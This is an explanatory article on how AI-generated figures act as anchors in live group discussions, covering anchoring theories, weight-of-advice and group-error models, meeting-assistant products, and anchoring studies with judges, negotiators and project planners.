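# AI-generated numbers as anchors in live group discussion

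## What is an anchor, and how does an AI's number enter a discussion?

When people see a number before making a numerical estimate, their estimate tends to move toward it, whether or not the number is informative. Psychologists call the number an anchor and the effect anchoring. They have studied it for about fifty years, mostly in experiments where people answer questions alone and the experimenter supplies the anchor. AI assistants are a newer source of anchors. A committee planning a budget can ask an assistant what a certain kind of project costs, or how likely it is to run late, and get a figure within seconds, often before most members have formed their own view. If the figure acts as an anchor, the group's decision may shift toward it before anyone has checked where it came from.

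The best-known demonstration of anchoring is an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Then they asked for the percentage itself. The number was plainly unrelated to the question, yet the median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. According to Mussweiler, Englich and Strack in *Anchoring effect*, most later experiments kept this two-step form, a comparison with the anchor followed by an open estimate.

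*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remains large after a correction for publication bias. The effect is weaker, and sometimes absent, when the anchor is a random number. It also seems to shrink when people have a financial reason to be accurate, although Tversky and Kahneman saw no such change in their study. So the wheel is a very clean example of anchoring but probably not a very strong one. Unlike the wheel, an AI assistant offers its figure as an answer to the question, so one would expect the figure to have a stronger effect. This also makes the effect harder to call a mistake, because moving toward a good estimate is often sensible.

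### Measuring the pull

The anchoring index expresses the strength of an anchor as a single number. It is the gap between the typical estimates of people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one, divided by the gap between the two anchors. For the wheel:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors had no influence, and an index of 1 means estimates moved as far apart as the anchors themselves. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman first had a separate group estimate each quantity without an anchor, then set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. This makes an anchor for a mountain's height about as extreme as an anchor for any other quantity, so researchers can average results from different questions.

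Researchers who study advice use a different measure, the weight of advice. It follows one person over time:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advised figure − first estimate)

Suppose a committee of five has to set a budget for a project. One member first estimates $140,000. The committee's AI assistant gives a figure of $100,000, and the member revises the estimate to $120,000. The member moved $20,000 of the $40,000 between the first estimate and the assistant's figure, so the weight the member gave the advice is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the member had ignored the assistant and 1 if the member had adopted its figure.

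The weight a member gives the assistant's number is hard to measure in a live meeting because the calculation needs the member's first estimate. In an experiment, the researcher asks for that estimate before showing the advice, but in a meeting hardly anyone writes down a number before the talking starts. The committee's minutes would show only that this member argued for 120. The member could have started at 140 and given the assistant a weight of 0.5, had 120 in mind all along (a weight of 0), or started at 200 and moved four fifths of the way to the assistant's figure (a weight of 0.8). The anchoring index can't be calculated from a single meeting either, because it requires a second committee that heard a different figure. An AI's number can therefore move a group a long way and leave no trace. Even the members may not be able to tell whether it moved them, if they never settled on a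 number before they heard one.

### Why a number pulls at all

Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring. The disagreement matters here because AI systems usually give reasons with their numbers, and the theories differ on how those reasons should affect anchoring.

Tversky and Kahneman themselves explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor and move away from it in steps until they reach a value that seems plausible. Since plausible values form a range, people who start outside it stop at the edge nearest the anchor. The committee member might find 100 too low, try 110, find that too low as well, and stop at 120, even though anything up to 160 would have seemed reasonable. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) turned this into a formula in which the distance covered is the number of steps completed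 so far multiplied by the length of a step. The formula implies that people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor, but four preregistered studies with 898 participants found no sign of this. In one of them, people estimated the lengths of rivers after hints of about half or double the true length. The high hints raised estimates by some 1,570 kilometres over the low ones, and a two-minute limit made no reliable difference. That study alone is a weak test, since the people under the limit answered faster but did not report feeling more hurried. From all four studies, Röseler and colleagues conclude that psychologists should discard the model in its present form, though they still think some adjustment model is the best hope for the field.

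On this account, reasons affect whether a number passes the plausibility check. If the assistant backs its 100 thousand with a list of cost items, the figure may pass straight away, and people won't start adjusting. Mussweiler and colleagues treat this as a gap in the theory. It explains why people adjust too little from an anchor they reject, but an anchor they find acceptable gives them no reason to adjust. People will usually find a well-argued figure from an AI acceptable.

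Mussweiler and Strack proposed instead that the cause lies in memory. To compare a quantity with an anchor, people test whether the anchor could be the true value, and mostly recall facts that fit it. Someone who wonders whether African countries could make up 65% of the United Nations thinks of how big the continent is. Those facts are still easy to recall when they make their estimate. The most direct support for this explanation, called the selective accessibility model, came from a word-recognition task. Participants first compared the average price of a German car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks. Those given the high anchor were then quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", while those given the low anchor were quicker to recognise words associated with cheap cars.

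This evidence has not held up well. *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, FORRT's entry in an online atlas of replications for the paper that reported the car study, lists one attempt to repeat the work, by Harris and colleagues in 2019, and records it as a failure. Whether the selective accessibility model itself is wrong remains open. Röseler and colleagues call the whole model falsified, citing that failure and a paper by the psychologist Štěpán Bahník. But another of Bahník's 2021 papers, *Anchoring without scale distortion*, finds selective accessibility easily compatible with new data, and Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, used eye movements to argue that neither mechanism should be dropped.

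*Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) shows most clearly what the memory account implies about reasons. It reports five experiments on a close relative of that account. When people were prompted to think of ways in which an item differed from the anchor, anchoring weakened. Prompting them to think of similarities changed nothing, presumably because they were already doing so. When people had first listed features of the item, anchoring grew, which Chapman and Johnson attributed to people having more facts to select from under the anchor's influence. This suggests that when an AI gives a figure, reasons the members would have thought of anyway add little to the anchoring, while unfamiliar reasons may strengthen it. If the assistant mentions three comparable projects that no member had heard of, all of them cheap, the committee has more facts that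 point to 100 thousand and no more that point to 180 thousand. Unfamiliar reasons are probably more common, since people tend to ask an assistant about what they don't know.

A third explanation, from Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon, is that an anchor distorts people's sense of the scale rather than their beliefs about the thing they are estimating. After a small number, larger numbers feel larger than they did. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) gives the example that 1,000 pounds may seem a fair guess at a giraffe's weight, but too high after a much smaller number has come up. The paper also argues that people's dislike of extreme answers contributes to anchoring. If anchors distort the scale, a bare "100 thousand" should influence estimates as much as the same figure with two pages of justification. The effect should also be brief, because the next amount somebody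 mentions distorts the scale again.

Bahník tested the second of these implications. A display like a slot machine gave each of 512 participants a random number between 1 and 1,000, and they judged whether an object, such as the Eiffel Tower, was larger or smaller than that many metres. They did this for thirteen objects, each with its own number, before estimating all thirteen sizes, so twelve other questions on the same scale came between every anchor and its estimate. Going from the lowest possible anchor to the highest still raised estimates by about 234 metres, which corresponds to an index of roughly 0.23. Scale distortion does not easily explain this effect. The participants worked alone and knew the numbers were random, so the experiment differs greatly from a committee discussion. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that an AI's figure from the first minutes of a discussion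 stops influencing people merely because a dozen other amounts have come up since.

All three accounts allow an anchor to influence people who give it no credence. In ordinary conversation, though, people often do give it credence. They assume that a speaker who mentions a number has some reason to, and they place their own estimate near it. Mussweiler and colleagues discuss this as conversational inference. It cannot explain the wheel of fortune result, but it may well account for most of the anchor's effect when someone has just asked an assistant for a cost estimate. In that case, the reasons given for the figure should matter a great deal, because listeners use them to judge whether to believe it.

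### How the figure reaches the group

An AI's number can enter a discussion in several ways, which differ in who hears the number, what form it takes, and how much of the AI's reasoning comes with it.

The oldest route is for one member to ask an ordinary assistant privately and read the answer out. Software makers have now built this into the meeting itself. Google lists a feature called Ask Gemini among the functions of Google Meet, its video-call service. Particle.news' *Google Begins Rolling Out 'Ask Gemini' in Google Meet for Workspace Users* describes it as a side panel that answers questions from the live captions, the web and documents the user has permission to open. Only the person who asked can see the replies, so the group hears whatever that person passes on, which is likely to be something like "It says about a hundred", without the reasons or caveats. The member may also leave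 out where the number came from, and the others will then take it for a colleague's estimate. If several members consult their own assistants, they may get different figures, which at least shows the group that the question is unsettled.

A shared assistant shows its answer to everyone at once. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, launched a product of this type in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026) describes adding Claude to a video call, where it takes notes, answers questions and builds documents and whiteboards while the team talks. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic launches new suits of AI office productivity tools*, calls it "an active, visible teammate". Sugue (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls*, reports that the beta runs on Google Meet for customers on the Team and Enterprise plans, that participants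 can ask questions aloud or in the chat, and that Claude replies in writing by default. A written reply can include reasons along with the number, and members can go back and read them. The number also stays in view, as does a figure that the assistant enters in a budget document during the call, even if nobody asked for it.

When a voice agent speaks its answer, everybody hears the number at the same moment, whether or not they are ready for it. They can't look away from it as they might from a chat window. Speech also leaves less room for supporting detail, and listeners hear that detail only once.

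The last route is easy to overlook because the number doesn't originate with the AI. An AI facilitator is a system that summarises a discussion, asks questions or prompts members, but has no vote. Suppose a member of the budget committee says, "maybe a hundred, I haven't really looked", and ten minutes later the facilitator posts a summary with the line "Estimated cost: 100 thousand". Without the member's name and doubt, the number looks like a finding, although neither the group nor the AI has estimated anything in the meantime. Live experiments on how groups respond to facilitators and other AI participants are few and recent.

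When all members see a figure at the same time, it can change how much they appear to agree as well as what they decide. Suppose the five members of the committee would have budgeted 90, 120, 140, 160 and 190 thousand, but nobody asked them beforehand. The assistant posts its figure of 100 thousand, and each member gives it a weight of 0.5. Real members would give it different weights, but equal weights keep the arithmetic simple. The members now favour 95, 110, 120, 130 and 145 thousand. Their average has fallen from 140 to 120 thousand, and the gap between the highest and lowest has shrunk from 100 to 50 thousand. If they now go round the table, they will find that they roughly agree on about 120 thousand, and they will have no way of knowing that they disagreed twice as much a few minutes earlier.

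## When is it a mistake for a group to move toward an AI's number?

A group makes a mistake by moving toward an AI's number only if it gives the number more weight than numbers of that kind deserve on average. The committee's average fell from 140 to 120 thousand after its assistant gave a figure of 100 thousand, but that alone doesn't show a mistake. The change brought the budget closer to the actual cost if the project ends up costing 115 thousand, and further from it if the project costs 150 thousand. Even a bad outcome would be weak evidence of a mistake, because good advice is sometimes wrong.

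A number from a spun wheel carries no information about the answer, so any difference between the estimates of people who saw 10 and people who saw 65 is an error. Most anchors outside the laboratory carry some information. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, gives the example of a buyer who prices a four-bedroom house by starting from what the three-bedroom house next door sold for. The buyer has to adjust for the extra bedroom, but the neighbour's price is a sensible place to start. Collins argues that an AI's estimate is like the neighbour's price, and disputes that some well-known experiments on AI advice show anchoring bias.

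A figure can influence people both as advice and simply as a number they have seen. *Advice taking under uncertainty* (Hütter and Fiedler, 2019) reports four experiments that presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. People gave the arbitrary anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still shifted their final judgments. It made no difference whether the advice supposedly came from a person or a computer. So some of an AI's influence on a committee may have nothing to do with how good its figure is. Whether the AI has too much influence overall depends on how much it should have, and that amount is different for a group than for one person.

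### The right weight for one person and for a group

In a simple model, n committee members estimate a cost independently. Each estimate equals the true cost plus a random error with variance s², so s is roughly how far a member typically misses. The AI's figure has its own random error, with variance t². Each member then revises their estimate, giving weight w to the AI's figure and 1 − w to their own, and the group takes the mean of the revised estimates.

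Averaging makes the members' own errors partly cancel, and their variance falls from s² to s²/n. The AI's error does not cancel, because every member has taken in the same one. The group's expected squared error, which is the squared miss averaged over many such questions, is therefore

(1 − w)² s²/n + w² t²

For one person, n is 1, and the weight that minimizes this is s²/(s² + t²). For the group, the weight is (s²/n)/(s²/n + t²), which is always lower.

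Suppose a group has five members, and each member and the AI typically miss by $20,000. Without the AI, the group's expected squared error is 400/5 = 80 (in thousands of dollars, squared). To get the best personal estimate, a member should give the AI a weight of 0.5, which halves that member's expected squared error from 400 to 200. But if all five do this, the group's error rises to 120, even though each member has reasoned soundly about their own estimate and made it more accurate. The AI's error accounts for 100 of that, and the members' own errors for only 20. The group would do best if each member gave the AI a weight of 1/6, which would reduce the group's error to about 67.

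This gets worse as the group grows. The table keeps both typical errors at 20 thousand and changes only the number of members.

| Members | Error without the AI | Error if each gives weight 0.5 | Error at the group's best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 200 (weight 1/2) |
| 2 | 200 | 150 | 133 (weight 1/3) |
| 3 | 133 | 133 | 100 (weight 1/4) |
| 5 | 80 | 120 | 67 (weight 1/6) |
| 20 | 20 | 105 | 19 (weight 1/21) |

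With a much more accurate AI, one that typically misses by only 5 thousand, the best weight for one person to give its number is about 0.94. When all five members use that weight, the group's squared error drops from 80 to about 22. The group's own best weight, 0.76, would lower it to about 19, so following an accurate AI helps greatly even if members follow it somewhat too closely. But if the AI's typical error is more than about 11.5 thousand, or 58% of a member's, a group of five does worse when each member uses the individually best weight than when they all ignore the AI.

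A group should weight an AI's number by how much of the total evidence is behind it. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll work out how to combine information that everybody has with information that only one person has, weighting each piece in proportion to the number of observations behind it. Suppose the AI's figure rests on ten past projects, and each of five members knows ten others that nobody else knows. One member alone should give the AI's figure half the weight, but the five together know fifty projects, so as a group they should give it a sixth.

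Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) identified the same problem in financial analysts' earnings forecasts. In *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, they proved that the average forecast gives too much weight to information all the analysts share. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, reports an experiment in which people estimated how often biased coins would land heads. Everyone saw one common set of flips, and each person also saw a private set. The simple average of their estimates had a typical error of 7.5 percentage points. Rilling then used people's guesses about what the others would answer to work out how far the common flips had pulled the average, and correcting for this cut the error to 5.3 points. The common flips were genuine evidence, but averaging estimates that all included them still made the result less accurate than it could have been. The participants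 did not talk to one another, and no AI was involved.

### What if members share a bias or hear one another?

The calculation assumes that the members and the AI are unbiased, that all their errors are independent, and that the group takes a mean. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* gives similar assumptions as the usual statistical basis for trusting a crowd's average, namely that people are unbiased and their errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Real committees often violate these assumptions, which sometimes makes the AI more useful.

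Suppose all five members tend to guess 20 thousand too low, on top of their random errors. Averaging can't remove an error that everybody makes, so the group's expected squared error without the AI is now 400 + 80 = 480. An unbiased AI with a typical error of 20 thousand, at a weight of 0.5, reduces it to 220, although the same AI at the same weight did harm when the members were unbiased. If the AI also tends to guess 20 thousand too low, the error rises to 520. If it tends to guess 20 thousand too high, the two biases cancel and the error is only 120, so a biased AI can help a biased group more than an unbiased AI would.

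A shared bias may also make members listen to one another more. In an experiment in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), members of groups whose first estimates leaned further in one direction gave more weight to what their peers thought. These groups also made larger errors later, even after the analysis allowed for each person's own bias and confidence.

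Hearing one another causes a different problem, double counting. *A potential problem with group epistemics* describes two people, Alice and Bob, who study mostly the same sources. Bob reaches a view much like Alice's, notices that she agrees, and becomes more confident, although her opinion is based on nothing he hadn't already read. Something similar can happen when committee members give their estimates in turn after hearing the AI's. Suppose each member gives equal weight to the AI's figure, their own estimate and every number a colleague has already announced. The fifth speaker gives the AI's figure a direct weight of one sixth, which would be the right total for a group of five when the AI is about as accurate as a member. But the AI's figure also makes up half of each colleague's number, so its total share of the fifth speaker's estimate is one half.

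On yes-or-no questions, an AI's verdict can keep a group from hearing any of its members' own impressions. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models people who judge in turn whether a news story is true, after seeing one AI verdict and all earlier judgments. If the AI is at least as accurate as one person's impression, the first person should side with it whatever their own impression is. The second person learns nothing new from that judgment, so they should side with the AI too, and so should everyone after them.

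If five members would each be right 70% of the time, a majority vote of their independent judgments would be right about 84% of the time. If each member sensibly defers to an AI that is right 75% of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 75%. An AI that is right 90% of the time would beat the vote. Real people seem to defer less than the model's ideal reasoners. When Lu and colleagues fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment, the average person gave the AI less weight than their own impression, but as much as three to six other people's judgments. Only a minority followed the AI straight away. The participants judged news stories one after another, with no discussion in which they could ask each other for reasons.

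### Experiments in which researchers supplied the figures

Bertrand Jayles and colleagues have tested how outside figures affect a crowd's accuracy by controlling which estimates people see. The figures were presented as other participants' estimates, and people read them alone on a screen, so these experiments differ quite a bit from a meeting with an AI. Their advantage is that the researchers knew the true answer and recorded each person's estimate before and after they saw the figure.

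Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, asked people in France and Japan to estimate quantities they knew little about. Each person gave an estimate, saw either the previous estimate in a sequence or an average of the previous three, and then gave a second estimate. Without telling participants, the researchers had inserted "virtual experts" who always gave the true answer and who made up 0%, 20%, 43% or 80% of the sequence. With no experts, seeing others' figures brought people's estimates closer together, but the middle of the distribution did not get significantly closer to the truth. When experts added information from outside the group, the middle did get closer to the truth, and the improvement was greater when there were more experts.

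The median weight people gave to the figure they saw was 0.34. They gave more weight to figures further from their own estimate, up to a point. Jayles and colleagues note that earlier work had found the opposite for questions people knew more about. If the same is true of AI-generated figures, a wildly wrong one would be most dangerous to a committee that knows very little about the question.

The next experiment replaced the true answers with wrong ones. In *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups* (Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues, 2020), 180 people estimated 32 quantities, from the number of objects in a picture to astronomical distances. On an average question, the inserted figures ranged from about an eighth of the true value to more than twenty times it. The group's median estimate improved over almost the whole range, and most when the inserted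 figures were too high.

People tend to underestimate large quantities, so a figure that was too high moved them toward the truth, and they rarely overshot because most moved only part of the way. A figure that was too low increased their error. In a simulation fitted to the data, with 43% of the estimates in the sequence coming from these hidden participants, their figures did harm only if they were more than about 2,000 times the truth or less than roughly a quarter of it. I don't expect the factor of 2,000 to carry over to budgets, where people have a much better idea of what is plausible.

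The inserted figures in that experiment were false, and choosing helpful ones required knowing the answer. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers avoided both problems in *Crowd control* (2021). They put 216 students into groups of 12 and showed each student real estimates from other members. Each student saw estimates chosen in three ways, which varied by question: at random, by closeness to the group's median, and by closeness to a point above the median. The researchers set that point using earlier data on how far people usually underestimate. For a group with a median of one million, for instance, the point was about 4.6 million.

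Individuals became more accurate in all three conditions. The group's median improved slightly with the random and median selections, and much more with the upward-shifted one. Even the slight improvement seems to have come from the underestimation bias, because students gave more weight to figures above their own estimate than to figures below it. This helps when people guess too low, but would presumably hurt when they guess too high.

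*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found that people followed a single averaged figure more than a list of the separate estimates behind it, but their accuracy improved by about the same amount either way. An AI assistant that answers "100 thousand" also gives one figure in place of a range of evidence, so people may follow it more closely than they would follow the underlying cases.

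### A test for a particular figure

Whether a group should move toward an AI's number depends on how accurate the AI is on the kind of question being discussed and whether its errors are independent of the group's.

To improve accuracy, a group should weight an AI's number by comparing the AI's typical error with a single member's. If the AI's errors are independent and about as large as a member's, the group should treat it as one more member, which gives it a weight of 1/6 in a committee of five. If its typical error is half as large, it counts as four extra members, and if a quarter as large, as sixteen. The committee could estimate the AI's error by asking it about finished projects and comparing its figures with the actual costs. The AI must not already have access to the answers, which is hard to ensure. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three language models on 568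 forecasting questions that had already been settled and found signs that the outcomes of 27% of them had appeared in the models' training data.

An AI's general reputation is a poor substitute for such a check. The models in Spiro's test, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were clearly less accurate than the human forecasting community on the same questions. Those models are now old, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a newer system that matches the benchmarks set by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Neither result is strong evidence of how well an AI can estimate the cost of a particular committee's project.

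Independence is harder to judge. The committee can check whether the AI and its own members missed in the same direction on past projects. If both were usually too low, their agreement on the next one is weak evidence. Their agreement is also weak evidence if the AI worked from the committee's own draft. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that the errors of people and language models on real forecasting and social science questions were positively correlated. Telling the model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. They also proved that if the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI's figures have at least some known relation to the truth, a cautious person who is unsure how good the AI is can use those figures in a way that is sure to help on average.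 If the errors are positively correlated, that guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate person.

Asking a second AI is not much of a check either. Spiro's three models came from three different companies, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable with yes-or-no questions, since an outcome that surprises one forecaster tends to surprise them all. Still, the result suggests that three matching answers are far weaker evidence than three independent ones. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that a less accurate source can add more if it makes different mistakes.

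If a committee of five can't establish how accurate the AI is but has reason to think its errors are independent, counting it as one more member is a fairly safe choice. If members typically miss by 20 thousand, giving the AI a weight of 1/6 improves the group's estimate as long as the AI typically misses by less than about 30 thousand. The drawback is that the group gains much less from a very good AI. If the AI typically misses by 5 thousand, the group's expected squared error would be about 56, compared with 19 with the best weighting.

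## How strongly do numbers pull judges and negotiators?

In well-known experiments on sentencing and a newer one on planning, replacing a low anchor with a high one moved people's answers by roughly a third to a half of the gap between the two. No AI took part, and the participants decided alone. But many were professionals doing a task from their own work, and some knew the number was meaningless, so they were wrong to move toward it at all.

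### Sentencing demands

In 2001, Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler asked German trial judges to decide a rape case from a written file containing statements from the victim, the defendant and witnesses, expert opinions, and the relevant parts of the penal code. The prosecutor demanded 34 months for some judges and 12 months for others. A computer science student played the prosecutor, so the judges had no reason to credit the demand with legal expertise. According to Mussweiler and colleagues, judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience still gave sentences almost 8 months longer after the high demand. Dividing 8 by the 22-month difference between the demands gives an anchoring index of about 0.36, the same as for the wheel of fortune. If the budget committee's assistant had the same influence, suggesting 150 thousand instead of 100 thousand would raise the budget by about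 18 thousand.

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by Englich, Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, tested random demands, which, unlike a student's, could not seem to have any thought behind them. As Englich describes in *Blind or Biased?* (2006), judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a demand for either three or nine months on probation and were clearly told that the number was random. They marked the demand as too low, too high or just right, and chose a sentence. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* gives the average sentences as about four months after the low demand and six after the high one, an anchoring index of about a third.

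In the next experiment, participants set the demand themselves by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to give the same three or nine months. The high roll again led to longer sentences, although 79% of participants said afterwards that the demand was not relevant to their decision. Englich, who ran the study, says that these participants were junior lawyers with their first experience in court. The experienced judges and prosecutors took part in other experiments. But in his popular account, quoted on Quotewise, Daniel Kahneman describes the people who rolled the dice as judges with more than fifteen years on the bench, and gives their average sentences as five and eight months.

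Other experiments used anchors that could come up during a real trial. In one, a journalist asked some judges whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, and asked others the same question about three years. In another, a spectator shouted either "Set him free!" or a demand for five years. In both experiments, judges gave longer sentences when the anchor was higher.

A 2005 experiment by the same group resembles a committee more closely because it followed an anchor from one person to the next. Defence lawyers read the rape case with a prosecutor's demand of 12 or 34 months and recommended a sentence. Those who saw the higher demand recommended longer sentences for their own client. None reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor, and many described trying to do the opposite. The researchers then showed each lawyer's recommendation, and the demand that preceded it, to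 a judge or prosecutor who acted as the trial judge. The higher demand led to longer sentences, and a statistical analysis suggested that most of this influence came through the defence lawyer's number. The two figures came from opposing sides, but the prosecutor's demand had already influenced the defence lawyer's recommendation, so relying on both would partly count the demand twice, as can happen in a committee.

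In that study, participants with experience in criminal law were about as strongly influenced by the anchor as those without it, and were more confident in their sentences. Confidence was unrelated to how far the anchor had moved them, so a committee can't assume that its most confident member has resisted an AI's number.

The main weakness of these studies is their small samples. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues list 19, 44 and 16 participants for the three studies published in 2001, and 42, 39 and 52 for three of those published in 2006. By their calculations, the 95% confidence intervals for two of the 2001 studies include zero, and those for the 2006 studies only just exclude it. The effect is in the same direction in all six studies, but the exact figure of eight months is unreliable.

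Englich also cites analyses of real court files, in which sentences closely followed prosecutors' requests. These files are weaker evidence of anchoring than they look, because prosecutors ask for longer sentences in worse cases, where judges would give longer sentences anyway.

### Listing prices and first offers

In a 1987 study, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents to value a house. Each agent received a ten-page booklet with the information that agents normally use to price a property. One version gave a listing price of $65,900, which was below the house's appraised value, and another gave $83,900, which was above it. Agents who saw the higher price gave higher valuations, despite their professional knowledge and the other information in the booklet.

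The listing price in this study is more like an AI's cost estimate than the dice are, because it usually reflects something about the house's value. That also makes it harder to call the agents' behaviour a mistake. Mussweiler and colleagues suggest that conversational inference may explain it. The experiment shows that a plausible figure influences professionals even when they have nine or ten pages of facts, but not how much of that influence was excessive.

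In bargaining, the anchor is usually the first offer. Adam Galinsky and Mussweiler reported in 2001 that final prices were higher when the seller made the first offer than when the buyer did. The advantage of going first disappeared when the other party thought about the first mover's limits, such as the lowest price a seller would accept.

Later studies have complicated this result. In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues combined 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. On average, people who moved first did better than people who moved second, by 0.42 standard deviations. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and when the researchers corrected for this, the advantage nearly vanished, to −0.03 with one method and 0.10 with another.

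The size of the first offer seems to matter more than who makes it. Across negotiations, the first offer and the final price had a correlation of 0.62. Part of this correlation may arise because negotiators who open high also concede less later. Experiments that assigned the opening offer avoid this problem. In those experiments, ambitious offers led to prices 1.14 standard deviations better than moderate offers did, before any correction for publication bias.

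Ambitious offers also led to more negotiations without a deal and left the other side less satisfied. Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments with 2,121 people, which showed the same pattern. In one, participants played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant, could pay at most $25 million, and received a scripted opening offer of $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher offers drew higher counteroffers but also made buyers angrier. That anger accounted for the damage to the relationship and the greater expectation that the negotiation would fail.

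First offers affected price less in negotiations over several issues than in negotiations over price alone. A committee that asks an AI only "What will it cost?" is closer to the price-only case. If the committee has to settle cost, scope and staffing together, one number may influence the outcome less, though none of the negotiation studies tested such a committee.

### Estimating how long a job will take

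People often plan projects in meetings, and few have reason to mislead one another about them. Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019), in *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, tested whether an anchor affects estimates of how long a task will take, and whether the effect lasts when people repeat the task. The 93 participants estimated how long they would need to judge 400 simple statements correctly, each comparing two two-digit numbers. Before the first estimate, one group had to say whether the task would take more or less than 3 minutes, and another group was asked the same about 20 minutes. A third group saw no anchor. Everyone then did the task and repeated both the estimate and the task twice, with no anchor shown. The researchers paid them for accurate estimates as well as for fast, correct work.

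The table gives the median estimates in seconds, with the anchoring index worked out from them.

| Round | After the 3-minute anchor | No anchor | After the 20-minute anchor | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | 480 | 890 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 345 | 600 | 870 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 420 | 550 | 780 | 0.35 |

The anchors did not change how long the work took, which was typically about 12 minutes in the first round and 10 in the third. Their effect on estimates faded with practice, and by the third round the low-anchor group no longer differed reliably from the group without an anchor, but the high-anchor group still did. The two anchored groups' estimates were still six minutes apart, although the anchoring question had been asked only once, before the first round.

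One reason is that the participants never learned how long they had taken, since the laboratory had no visible clocks and the researchers gave no feedback. When asked afterwards how long the last round had lasted, participants also gave answers that differed by anchor. Those who tried to correct their estimates from experience were therefore relying on memories that were off in the same direction. Lorko and colleagues argue that companies often create similar conditions, because planners seldom receive detailed records of how long each task took. A committee that keeps such records would probably stop being influenced by a bad figure sooner.

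The experiment also shows how an anchor can improve estimates by accident. In the first round, people without an anchor underestimated the time by an average of 164 seconds, while those with the high anchor overestimated it by only 77 seconds, because the anchor offset the optimism of first-time planners. In the later rounds, that optimism had gone, and the group without an anchor was almost exactly right on average, but the high-anchor group was still about two minutes too high.

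### Which results hold up?

Many of the original studies were small, so the best estimates come from combining them. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of legal decisions with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. They analysed comparisons of an anchor with no anchor separately from those of a high anchor with a low one. To correct for publication bias, they used a method that estimates how many weak results are missing and fills them in. The negotiation figures below use a different correction, which averages over 36 statistical models. All effects are in standard deviations.

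| Comparison | Average effect | After correction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal decisions: anchor or no anchor | 0.58 | 0.40 | Bystranowski and colleagues |
| Legal decisions: high or low anchor | 0.91 | 0.62 | Bystranowski and colleagues |
| Negotiation: moving first or second | 0.42 | 0.10 | Petrowsky and colleagues |
| Negotiation: ambitious or moderate first offer | 1.14 | 0.56 | Petrowsky and colleagues |

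If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.62 means that someone who saw the high anchor would give a higher answer than someone who saw the low one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if the anchors had no effect. Effect sizes like this can't be converted directly into an anchoring index, because they depend on how far apart the anchors were and how much people disagreed to begin with.

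The corrections are uncertain. Bystranowski and colleagues warn that such methods perform poorly when the true effect varies a lot between studies, as it does here. For example, in research with experienced international arbitrators, one comparison of a high and a low anchor gave an effect of 1.75 and another gave 0.03. For ambitious first offers, the interval around the corrected estimate of 0.56 just includes zero, although a separate test of the published results found evidence of a real effect.

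Before correction, the effect of a high anchor compared with a low one in legal decisions is close to the 0.825 average that *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found across all fields. Anchors have a weaker effect on the prices people will pay or accept. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of such prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early experiments had suggested. The effect was larger when the anchor was not random.

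Numbers that just happen to be nearby have much less influence. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds small or no effects when people see an anchor without comparing it to the thing they are estimating. In one of the better studies, discussed on the blog Replication Index, the price of the previous car at a classic-car auction affected the next sale by about 0.2 standard deviations. So an incidental figure on a slide probably has little effect on a budget.

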